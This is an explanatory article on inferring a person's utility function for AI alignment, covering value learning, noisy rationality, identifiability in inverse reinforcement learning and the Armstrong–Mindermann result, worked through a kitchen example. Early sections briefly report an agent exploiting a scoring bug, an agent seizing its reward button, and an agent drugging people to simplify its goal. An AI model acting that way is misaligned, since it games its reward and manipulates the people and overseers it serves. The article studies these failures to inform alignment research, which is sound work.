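# Inferring a utility function from behaviour or an environment, and communicating one to an agent

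## The problem and the terms in which it is stated

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of the world, with higher numbers for what someone prefers. Research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, often starts by representing those wants as a utility function. A machine that acts on people's behalf then has to obtain that function from somewhere.

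### From writing the function to learning it

Programmers could write the utility function down themselves. This works for chess, because checkmate is easy to define, but it tends to go wrong with looser goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a trained agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that gave a high score for crashing round in circles. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give two general reasons to expect such failures. First, human values are specific, so a list of them is hard to complete. For example, a future in which one happy experience repeats until the heat death of the universe contains plenty of happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it has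 no variety or growth. Second, once a capable system optimises a proxy for the goal, the proxy tends to stop tracking the goal. This is known as Goodhart's law.

Programmers could try to avoid writing down a utility function by using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They would press a reward button whenever they liked what the agent did. However, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that a clever enough agent gets more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the person holding it wants.

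Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed a *value learner* instead. Such an agent does not know its utility function at the start. It holds a probability distribution over candidate functions and updates the distribution as observations come in. In symbols, it takes the action a with the highest value of

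Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where h ranges over the histories that might follow a, and U over the candidates. The inner sum scores a history by every candidate at once, each weighted by how probable the evidence in that history makes it. A plan to steal the button no longer gets its score from the button.

Dewey attached the condition that the designers must give the agent an idea of what counts as evidence about the function. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, and much of the later work tries to do so. Learning values also differs from learning facts because the agent's current values may give it a reason to tamper with the process. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, calls this process value selection, since the agent selects the values it will come to have. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug.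 An agent whose job is to satisfy people could make its job easier by handing out the drug.

### The terms, in one kitchen

Anna can wash her dirty dishes by hand, run an old dishwasher that breaks a glass one time in ten, or leave them. Her *preference ordering* ranks the possible results from best to worst: clean dishes without effort, clean dishes after washing by hand, dirty dishes, and a broken glass. This ranking is enough to choose between washing by hand and leaving the dishes. It isn't enough to decide whether to run the dishwasher, which has a good chance of the best result and a small chance of the worst. *Values*, an online reference page on the theory of agents, notes that an ordering alone gives no way to judge an action whose result is uncertain.

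A utility function shows how much better one result is than another, which a ranking does not. Suppose the four results are worth 1, 0.7, 0 and −4. Using the machine is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 on average, which is better than leaving the dishes but worse than washing by hand. If the glasses had been her grandmother's and a broken one counted as −20, the machine would average −1.1, the worst of the three options, though the ranking of results would be the same.

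The expected-utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern states that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) represents the evening in a form that a machine can compute with. It has states (dirty, clean, broken glass), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given present state and action. It also has a *reward function*, which is a utility function applied at each step that assigns a number to each combination of state and action. When the dishes are dirty, Anna's reward function assigns 0.7 to washing by hand, 0.5 to running the machine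 and 0 to leaving them. A *policy* is a rule that determines what she does in each state. *Regret* is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, so if she leaves the dishes and the process ends that evening, her regret is 0.7.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *planner* for a rule that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. The planner includes all the person's rationality and biases. Given Anna's rewards, a perfectly rational planner outputs washing by hand, while one that avoids every chore longer than five minutes outputs leaving the dishes dirty. An observer sees only the policy. Many reward functions can fit that policy even if Anna is rational, and more can if nobody knows how rational she is.

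### What one choice tells an observer

Anna may wash up on Monday and run the machine on Tuesday with nothing else changed. The Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction* credits Nielsen and Jensen with the first algorithms that cope with this sort of thing, by treating inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying true utility function. *Noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, gives the deviations a definite shape: a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in the simplest case, as

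P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

| Anna's option | Value | Probability at β = 0 | At β = 1 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash by hand | 0.7 | 33% | 43% | 72% |
| Run the machine | 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 26% |
| Leave the dishes | 0 | 33% | 21% | 2% |

As β grows without limit, the probability that she washes by hand approaches 1. Doubling every value and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has larger rewards or chooses more reliably.

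With this formula, a person's choice can be used as evidence of what they value. Suppose a household robot does not know how much Anna minds a broken glass. Either it counts −4, as above, or it is no worse than dirty dishes and counts 0, which would make the machine worth 0.9. The robot's designers give each hypothesis a probability of one half and set β to 5. Anna then washes by hand. That choice has probability 0.72 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the first rises to 73%. The next evening the robot can start the machine or leave the dishes for Anna to wash by hand. Before it observed her choice, both options had an expected utility of 0.70. Now the machine's is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.61, so the robot leaves the dishes for Anna. The robot is a simple example of Dewey's value learner, and it uses noisy rationality to interpret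 her choice.

Jeon and colleagues derive this rule as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, for a person whose choices are on average within some fixed distance of the best. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from axioms. The central axiom is that the relative preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Pitis intends the axioms as advice for designing agents, not as a description of people, and grants that the central one fails when options resemble each other. In the kitchen example, if the dishwasher had a second button that did exactly what the first does, the formula at β = 5 would cut Anna's probability of washing by hand from 72% to 57%, even though the extra button wouldn't matter to a real person.

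*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the rule as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. The paper notes that standard practice treats β as one fixed number for the overall noise. The rule is an example of a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or valued that observation alone cannot supply.

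The robot's even starting odds were arbitrary. A *simplicity prior* is a general rule for setting starting probabilities that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A hypothesis's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis of n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use weights of this kind over all computable environments. If the hypothesis that Anna minds broken glass has a description three bits longer than its rival's, it starts at odds of 1 to 8. One evening of washing by hand multiplies those odds by 2.7 and two evenings by 7.2. The hypothesis becomes more probable than its rival only after the third evening, when the factor reaches about 19 and so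 exceeds 8.

The bit count depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the counts for any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

### Three forms of the problem

Researchers have posed the problem in three forms. In the first, a machine infers a person's utility function from their choices, for example by watching them wash the dishes or by seeing which of two results they pick as better. In the second, the person communicates the function to the machine, either by writing a specification or through an exchange in which each responds to the other. In the third, the machine must infer the function using only a physical world in which nothing is labelled as an agent.

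Inferring a utility function from behaviour, inferring one from an environment and communicating one to an agent are not sharply distinct. Jeon and colleagues use the same formula to model demonstrations, comparisons, hand-written reward functions and a press of the off switch as choices from a set of options. They also apply it to the state of a room, since someone must have wanted the shoes lined up at the entrance.

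Ambitious value learning is an extreme version of the first form. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, for an AI system to maximise. A system that imitated people would at best match their performance, but one that optimised this function more capably than people do could do better for them than they would do for themselves.

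Shah presents this as an answer only to the specification problem, which is the problem of defining the behaviour one would want from the system, and therefore assumes unlimited data and computing power. The data may include what a person does when placed in an arbitrarily complicated simulation with fake memories of their life so far. This idealisation sets aside the practical risks that the system acts on its estimate before the estimate has settled, that the estimate fails in circumstances unlike those it came from, or that the learning gets stuck on a poor solution. The remaining question is whether the utility function is *identifiable*, meaning that ideal data of a given kind would determine it, up to changes that make no difference.

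A commenter on Shah's post objected that someone with different memories is a different person with different values, so the simulated lives would not yield one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, including their real memories. He also accepted that if values shift this much with experience, every framework in which an AI maximises a human utility function is in trouble. This is a large concession, because he agreed in the same discussion that even people's considered goals probably depend on which moral arguments they happen to hear.

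### Agents outside the world and inside it

So far, the example has treated Anna as separate from her kitchen. In an MDP, the agent is whatever chooses the actions. This is the *agent-environment model*, in which the agent is outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. The purest case is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not imagine being simulated by the game. Events in the game cannot overwrite the player's policy.

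An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it acts in. Demski and Garrabrant list four consequences of this. The agent has no well-defined channels for input and output. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a full model of it. It can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

One can partly adapt the standard model to do this. Everitt and Hutter let the state of the world alter the agent's policy, and define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility function and the human's. The agent's function takes histories of actions and observations as input, while the human's takes sequences of world states, so they first translate the human's function into the agent's terms and put both on the same scale. But they start by assuming a designer with a true utility function, and their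 model does not specify which part of the world's state is the designer.

Here the machine must also work out whose utility function to infer. In an MDP, the policy is Anna's by definition, but a complete physical description of her house lists only particles and their motions, without identifying Anna. The description uses a different *ontology*, the set of things and states a world model uses to describe the world, and the machine's ontology may change again as it learns more physics. Some region of the particles corresponds to Anna. Other regions correspond to the dishwasher, to the thermostat, and to Anna and her flatmate taken together, and all of them respond to their surroundings in ways that a utility function could describe. To infer Anna's function, the machine has to pick out her region first, and then decide which events at its edge count as choices.

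Orseau and Ring, whose work Wyeth and Hutter discuss, took this idea to its limit with an agent that is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this makes a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system meant to learn what humans want could reliably identify humans in the world, and warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to the stolen button problem. Another commenter on Shah's post had raised the same objection to learning from data in general, arguing that an instruction pointing at all past data is not as short as it looks, because it is hard to point at what a human is. Shah replied that the next four posts in the series made most of the commenter's points, but not this one or the point that data from inside a brain would still need interpreting.

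## A reward function inferred from a rational agent's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an MDP, so there is no need to find Anna among the particles, only to infer the reward function she is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and policy, and lacks only the reward.

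An observer who only wants to copy Anna could stop at her policy. Observers look for the reward behind it in the hope that the reward will still be right when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of highway driving, where repeating an expert's exact movements would fail because the traffic is different each time. They note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the most "transferable" definition of a task. They also admit that they cannot guarantee that their algorithms recover the expert's true reward.

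### Many rewards for one optimal policy

Suppose Anna's flat has two rooms, A and B, and at each step she can stay where she is or move to the other room. She has a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which she multiplies a reward for every step she has to wait for it. For now, her reward depends only on which room she is in. The observer sees that she always goes to B and stays there.

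Ng and Russell's central theorem, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, says that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, and P_π holds those under the policy. The term (I − γP_π)^(−1)R is the discounted reward Anna will collect from each state if she follows her policy. So the inequality means that she could not gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to her policy. In the flat, it reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this, and so do 0 and 1000, or 5 and 5.

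In the last pair, both rooms are equally good, so every policy is optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by picking the one that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. This gives an algorithm a reward to output, but Anna's behaviour provides no evidence that her reward is the one with the widest separation.

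Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the constant reward and the changes of unit or zero point that make no difference to any utility function. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards both explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. The observer can reduce this second kind by changing the environment, as a psychologist studying a mouse can move the walls of the maze.

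Their theorem concerns a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. If the observer can impose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as far as is theoretically possible. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, choosing each experiment greedily matches the best possible selection up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee excludes agents whose reward is constant, because such an agent may happen to behave as if it wanted something.

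Shah's idealised observer has this freedom to experiment because they can place a person in any simulated situation, whereas someone who watches Anna at home sees only how she behaves in one flat.

### The exact ambiguity for a noisily rational agent

If Anna is perfectly optimal, her behaviour shows only which action is best, but if she is noisily rational, how often she takes each action also indicates how much better one is than another. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what noisily rational behaviour still leaves unknown about the reward function. In their model the agent maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for the entropy (randomness) of its choices, so its best policy has the exponential form of noisy rationality. With the noise set to 1, the derivation takes three lines.

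The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The agent chooses with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), the value of being in state s, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

With enough observations, the observer can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting, but the counts don't determine V. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever value one assigns to each state, the last formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and those values. This is because, with n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers, while the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That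 leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state.

Now suppose Anna's reward depends on both her action and her room, γ is 0.9, and she is equally likely to stay or move in either room. The logarithm of each action's probability is then log(1/2) = −0.693. The table gives the rewards for two choices of V.

| Room and action | Reward if V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 0 | Reward if V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
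| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| A, move | −0.693 | −9.693 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 9.307 |

Under the first reward, she does not care what she does. The figure is −0.693 rather than 0 only because it has to cancel the entropy bonus. Under the second, she hates going into B and loves coming out. From A, the prospect of coming out again exactly makes up for her dislike of going in. From B, the pleasure of leaving exactly offsets the loss of a good position. So in both rooms she still chooses between her two options with equal probability, and an observer could not tell the two cases apart however long they watched her.

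Many algorithms fix V without evidence. Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy methods in effect treat V as the same in every state, which amounts to assuming that the person never looks ahead. In the flat example, that assumption gives the first column.

### A jammed door

The difference between the two rewards matters when the flat changes. Suppose the door jams on B's side, so that anyone in B who tries to move stays in B. A machine that has learned the first reward is indifferent between pushing the door and sitting still. A machine that has learned the second gets 9.307 for every push and 0.307 for every step of sitting still, so it recommends pushing the jammed door forever, for a discounted total of about 93. If it starts in A, it will even accept the penalty of 9.693 for entering B so that it can start pushing.

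A well-known result about *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to speed up an agent's learning, helps to explain what went wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of extra reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. The extra reward for going from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the state and is called a potential. Over a whole history, successive terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

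The second reward is the first one shaped with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10. The table attaches this reward to the attempt to move, so its values assume that the door works. If the reward depended instead on where Anna ends up, the shaping would be harmless in any flat, and pushing the jammed door would earn −0.693 − 9 + 10 = 0.307, the same as staying.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate source of ambiguity, which they call *S′-redistribution*. Moving reward among the possible results of an action doesn't change behaviour if the expected reward stays the same, and neither does changing the reward for a transition that never happens. While the door worked, nobody tried to leave B and failed, so the observations would be the same whether the reward for failing to leave was 0.307, 9.307 or minus a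 million. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution together account for all the ambiguity for a noisily rational agent.

### The same problem in economics

Cao and colleagues trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control of a system reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and to work in economics in the 1970s, including Sargent's on wages and the demand for labour. They also cite Lucas's critique of 1976, which raises the same problem as the jammed door. Lucas argued that economic models consist of people's decision rules, and that these rules change when the government changes its policy. To predict what people will do under the new policy, an economist needs to know their actual rewards, because a different reward that reproduces their past decisions may give the wrong forecast.

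Economists use models of *dynamic discrete choice* to describe people who repeatedly pick from a short list of options while considering the future. These models usually explain randomness in choices differently from machine learning. Anna makes no mistakes, but each option carries a small extra benefit or cost that day, which she can see and the economist cannot. If these extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula. The algebra above then applies, apart from a constant, so the economist also cannot determine one number per state.

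A common remedy is to set the reward of one action to zero in every state. If staying is worth 0 in both rooms, the formula gives V = 6.93 in both, and a reward of 0 for moving too. This does no harm as long as the door works, but it does more than choose a zero point, because it fixes one number for each room rather than one in total. It is therefore an assumption about Anna that only evidence about her could support. If her real reward is the second one, the model predicts that she will push the jammed door half the time, when she would in fact push it 99.99% of the time.

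### Observations that settle the reward

Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations is often enough. Suppose the observer sees two policies that come from the same reward function but with different discount factors or different transition probabilities. The reward is then determined up to a constant, provided the pair of environments is what they call *value-distinguishing*. This condition says that the equation

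w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in every state. (The marks ~ refer to the second environment.) In other words, no error in V can hide in both environments at once. The flat passes the test with any two different discount factors. It also passes with one discount factor if the observer sees Anna both before and after the door jams.

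The next table shows how each of the two rewards would make a noisily rational Anna behave in some new situations.

| What the observer watches | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working door, γ = 0.9: she moves | 50% | 50% |
| Jammed door, in B: she pushes it | 50% | 99.99% |
| Working door, γ = 0.5: she is in A at the next step | 50% | 98% |
| Last step before she leaves the flat for good, in A: she stays | 50% | 99.99% |

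The method in the last row uses a deadline. On the final step she has no future rewards to weigh, so her choice reflects only the immediate reward. Kim and colleagues used this idea to identify rewards that do not vary over time, and Cao and colleagues extended it to environments with random transitions. The method requires that the person can reach every state in the same number of steps, by sufficiently varied routes. For the flat, a horizon of two steps is enough.

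Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. A person who tosses a coin in both rooms must then value them equally, since any preference for B would show in her moves. The observer no longer needs a second experiment, but the assumption rules out the possibility that Anna likes or dislikes moving itself. Most policies also don't fit any reward that depends only on the state.

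Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards and transitions. They gave the algorithm the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, so there was no sampling error. From six random starts, it found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

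In practice, the second environment has to differ enough from the first that small measurement errors don't lead to large errors in the inferred values. If Anna has the second reward and her discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89, she will be in A at the next step 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. An observer who mistakenly measures 53.5% will conclude that V(B) is 14 when it is 10. The test avoided this problem by using exact policies and two discount factors that were far apart. It is also hard to see how to get the second policy outside a simulation. People don't have a known discount factor that an experimenter can lower to 0.25, and using two people instead requires assuming that they want the same things. Changing the environment, as in the door example, is more realistic.

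### When the observer's assumptions are wrong

Skalse and Abate studied the case where the observer has only one environment and may have misjudged it. They covered three planners, which they call behavioural models. The first is perfectly optimal. The second, which they call Boltzmann rationality, picks actions noisily but values each action as if every later choice will be perfect. The third, which Cao and colleagues use, takes its own future randomness into account.

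Their first result covers an observer who has the right planner and will use the reward in the environment where the data came from. For either noisy planner, every reward that fits the data then ranks all possible policies in the same order, so the ambiguity doesn't matter. For the perfectly optimal planner, the fitting rewards agree about which policies are best but may rank the others differently. That agreement requires the observed behaviour to include every optimal action. If Anna has two equally good options and always takes the same one, the observer can't be sure of recovering her best policies.

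The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, every policy the observer could have seen fits pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

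The flat shows how a tiny change in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose Anna is indifferent, and an algorithm has settled on the second reward, which fits her behaviour equally well. Under that reward, the best plan is to go to B and stay there if the discount factor is 0.91, but to go to A and stay there if it is 0.89. Each arrival in B contributes an extra (γ − 0.9) × 10, which is zero at 0.9, positive above it and negative below it. If the algorithm had happened to set V(B) to 10,000 instead of 10, the false preference would be a thousand times as strong and could outweigh almost anything Anna really cared about.

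These theorems describe the worst case. They show that the data cannot rule out a disastrous reward, but not how often a sensible algorithm would choose one. An algorithm that favours small rewards would probably not have chosen V(B) = 10,000. The distance is also relative to the reward's full range, so a mistake about someone who hardly cares counts as much as a mistake about someone who cares a great deal. Still, Abbeel and Ng's field valued reward functions because they were supposed to transfer, and Skalse and Abate show that data from one environment do not guarantee that a reward learned there will transfer to another.

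An observer can also have the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor from the start. Anna might believe that the door sticks when it does not, or be more patient than the observer assumes. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three planners is robust to either error, however small. Optimising the inferred reward may then produce the wrong policies even in the environment where the observer collected the data.

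What about errors in the planner itself? The answers vary with what the observer wants from the reward:

- An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. The exact shape of the noise doesn't matter.
- To get the right ranking of all policies, the observer may be wrong about how noisy the person is but about nothing else. This holds for both noisy planners.
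- An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no room for error at all.

The condition in the first case is mild, but people can break it for good reasons. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. Someone who knows they make mistakes may well prefer the direct train, even though a perfect traveller would choose the faster route. If the traveller often takes the direct train, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would treat this as evidence that they value something about it, such as the view.

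Nearly all of this work also makes the doubtful assumption that people discount exponentially, with the same γ at every step. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so that a delay of one day matters much more when it starts today than when it starts in a year. No single γ describes such a person, and the theorems have already ruled out robustness to much smaller errors. An experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which they also cite, is somewhat encouraging. It found that wrong planners can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate. To benefit from this, an observer needs to find out how a person's choices depart from rationality while using those same choices to infer the reward.

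## Inference when the person's rationality is unknown

Anna leaves the dinner dishes in the sink every evening. She may not mind dirty dishes, or she may mind them but put off any chore that takes longer than five minutes. An observer who doesn't know which has to infer both her reward function and her planner from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to determine them, and they argue that preferring simpler explanations does not help.

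### Any reward fits any behaviour

The proof assumes the easiest case for the observer, who knows how the environment works and knows Anna's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every state. Watching her further would teach the observer nothing more. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is *compatible* with π if the planner turns the reward function into that policy, so that p(R) = π. The observer has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

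Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Anna's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It rules out only the planners that could not output her policy under any reward function.

If Anna were perfectly rational, an observer could remove much of the ambiguity by changing her environment, but this doesn't work when her rationality is unknown. Watching her in many kitchens is the same as watching her in one large environment where the kitchen is part of the state, and Theorem 1 applies to that environment too.

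A Bayesian observer meets the same obstacle. To learn from Anna's behaviour, they need to know how probable it would be if her reward were R:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

This cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the result as an instance of Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

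A cautious machine might give up on finding Anna's reward and look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever it is. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann borrow, limits how well this can go. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for any policy π the machine might follow,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of π when the true reward is R. In words, some reward function makes the policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible. A short argument shows why. Suppose the machine's policy is worth v under R, where the best policy is worth b and the worst is worth w. Its regret is b − v under R and v − w under −R. These add up to b − w, so one of them is at least half of b − w. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the theorem.

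With two options, washing up and leaving the dishes, the worst possible regret is 2. A machine that always washes up could incur all of that regret. One that tosses a coin to decide has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

### Three degenerate pairs

Results like Theorem 1 are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method succeeds on every possible problem. Researchers usually address this problem with a simplicity prior, since most of the hypotheses that cause trouble are bizarre and need long descriptions, but in this case the troublesome hypotheses have very short descriptions.

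Suppose that Anna really has the rewards given earlier, plus −1 for throwing the plates out of the window. Her planner picks the best option that takes less than five minutes. Loading the machine takes longer than that, so she leaves the dishes. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs using nothing except her policy:

- The *indifferent planner* outputs her policy whatever the reward is. Its partner is a reward of zero for everything.
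- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner pays 1 for whatever Anna does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner pays −1 for whatever Anna does and 0 for anything else.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed. For any planner p, −p is the planner that reverses the sign of a reward before acting on it, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Reversing both signs in Anna's real pair gives the last row of the table. Every row is compatible with her leaving the dishes.

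| Planner | Wash by hand | Run machine | Leave | Throw out | A machine that maximised this reward would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quick option (real) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | wash up |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | do anything |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | leave the dishes |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | do anything except leave them |
| Worst quick option | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | throw the plates out |

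In the indifferent and greedy rows Anna never makes a mistake. In the anti-greedy row she does nothing else.

### Why a simplicity prior does not remove them

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces Anna's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so their complexity should be close to the minimum.

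To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann define four conversions. Three of them, F₁ to F₃, take any pair, run its planner on its reward to get the policy, and build one of the degenerate pairs from that policy. The fourth, F₄, reverses both signs. Let K(p, R) be the description length of a pair in some programming language. The language is *c-reasonable* if no conversion ever adds more than c bits:

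K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and every i

The condition is plausible for small c because each conversion takes only a few instructions. A greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares rewards and keeps the highest. The results depend on this condition, which would fail in a language that writes Anna's real pair as "0" and everything else as an enormous string. But someone would already need to know the real pair to invent that language.

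**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair. Applying F₁ to it gives the indifferent planner with zero reward. By the language condition, this new pair is at most c bits longer than (p, R). It is also compatible, so it can't be shorter. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ gives the same bounds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

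**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, if (p, R) is compatible with the policy, then so is (−p, −R), and their lengths differ by at most c bits.

The pair (−p, −R) is compatible with π because, by the definition of −p, (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Applying F₄ to (p, R) gives (−p, −R), so (−p, −R) is at most c bits longer than (p, R). Applying F₄ again gives back (p, R), so (p, R) is at most c bits longer than (−p, −R).

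If c is 10, the prior odds between Anna's real reward and its exact opposite lie between 1,024 to 1 in favour and 1,024 to 1 against, and the proposition doesn't determine where in that range they fall. More data cannot change the odds, because both pairs predict everything Anna does equally well.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. Penalising slow programs would count against a greedy planner that runs Anna's policy once for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, and a greedy planner that can read the reward's source code can use it to do the same. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had also heard the suggestion that planner and reward should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures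 of them, such as a pair that treats Anna as indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the rest.

### Is the right answer more complex?

The propositions don't show whether Anna's real pair is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't (Conjecture 9). They support this with qualitative arguments because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair, and they note that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

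The paper first argues that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of detail about bias. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complete policy already includes what the person would pay in each case. As the paper recognises, the argument therefore shows that the pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy.

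The next argument is that people's judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles, and found that they disagreed about which answers were rational. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side. Picking out one reasonable pair therefore requires information about the judge that isn't in Anna's policy. This argument is stronger, but it mostly shows that there are many reasonable pairs, and a simplicity prior would need only one of them to be simple.

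People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. The paper calls this indicative, but not a proof.

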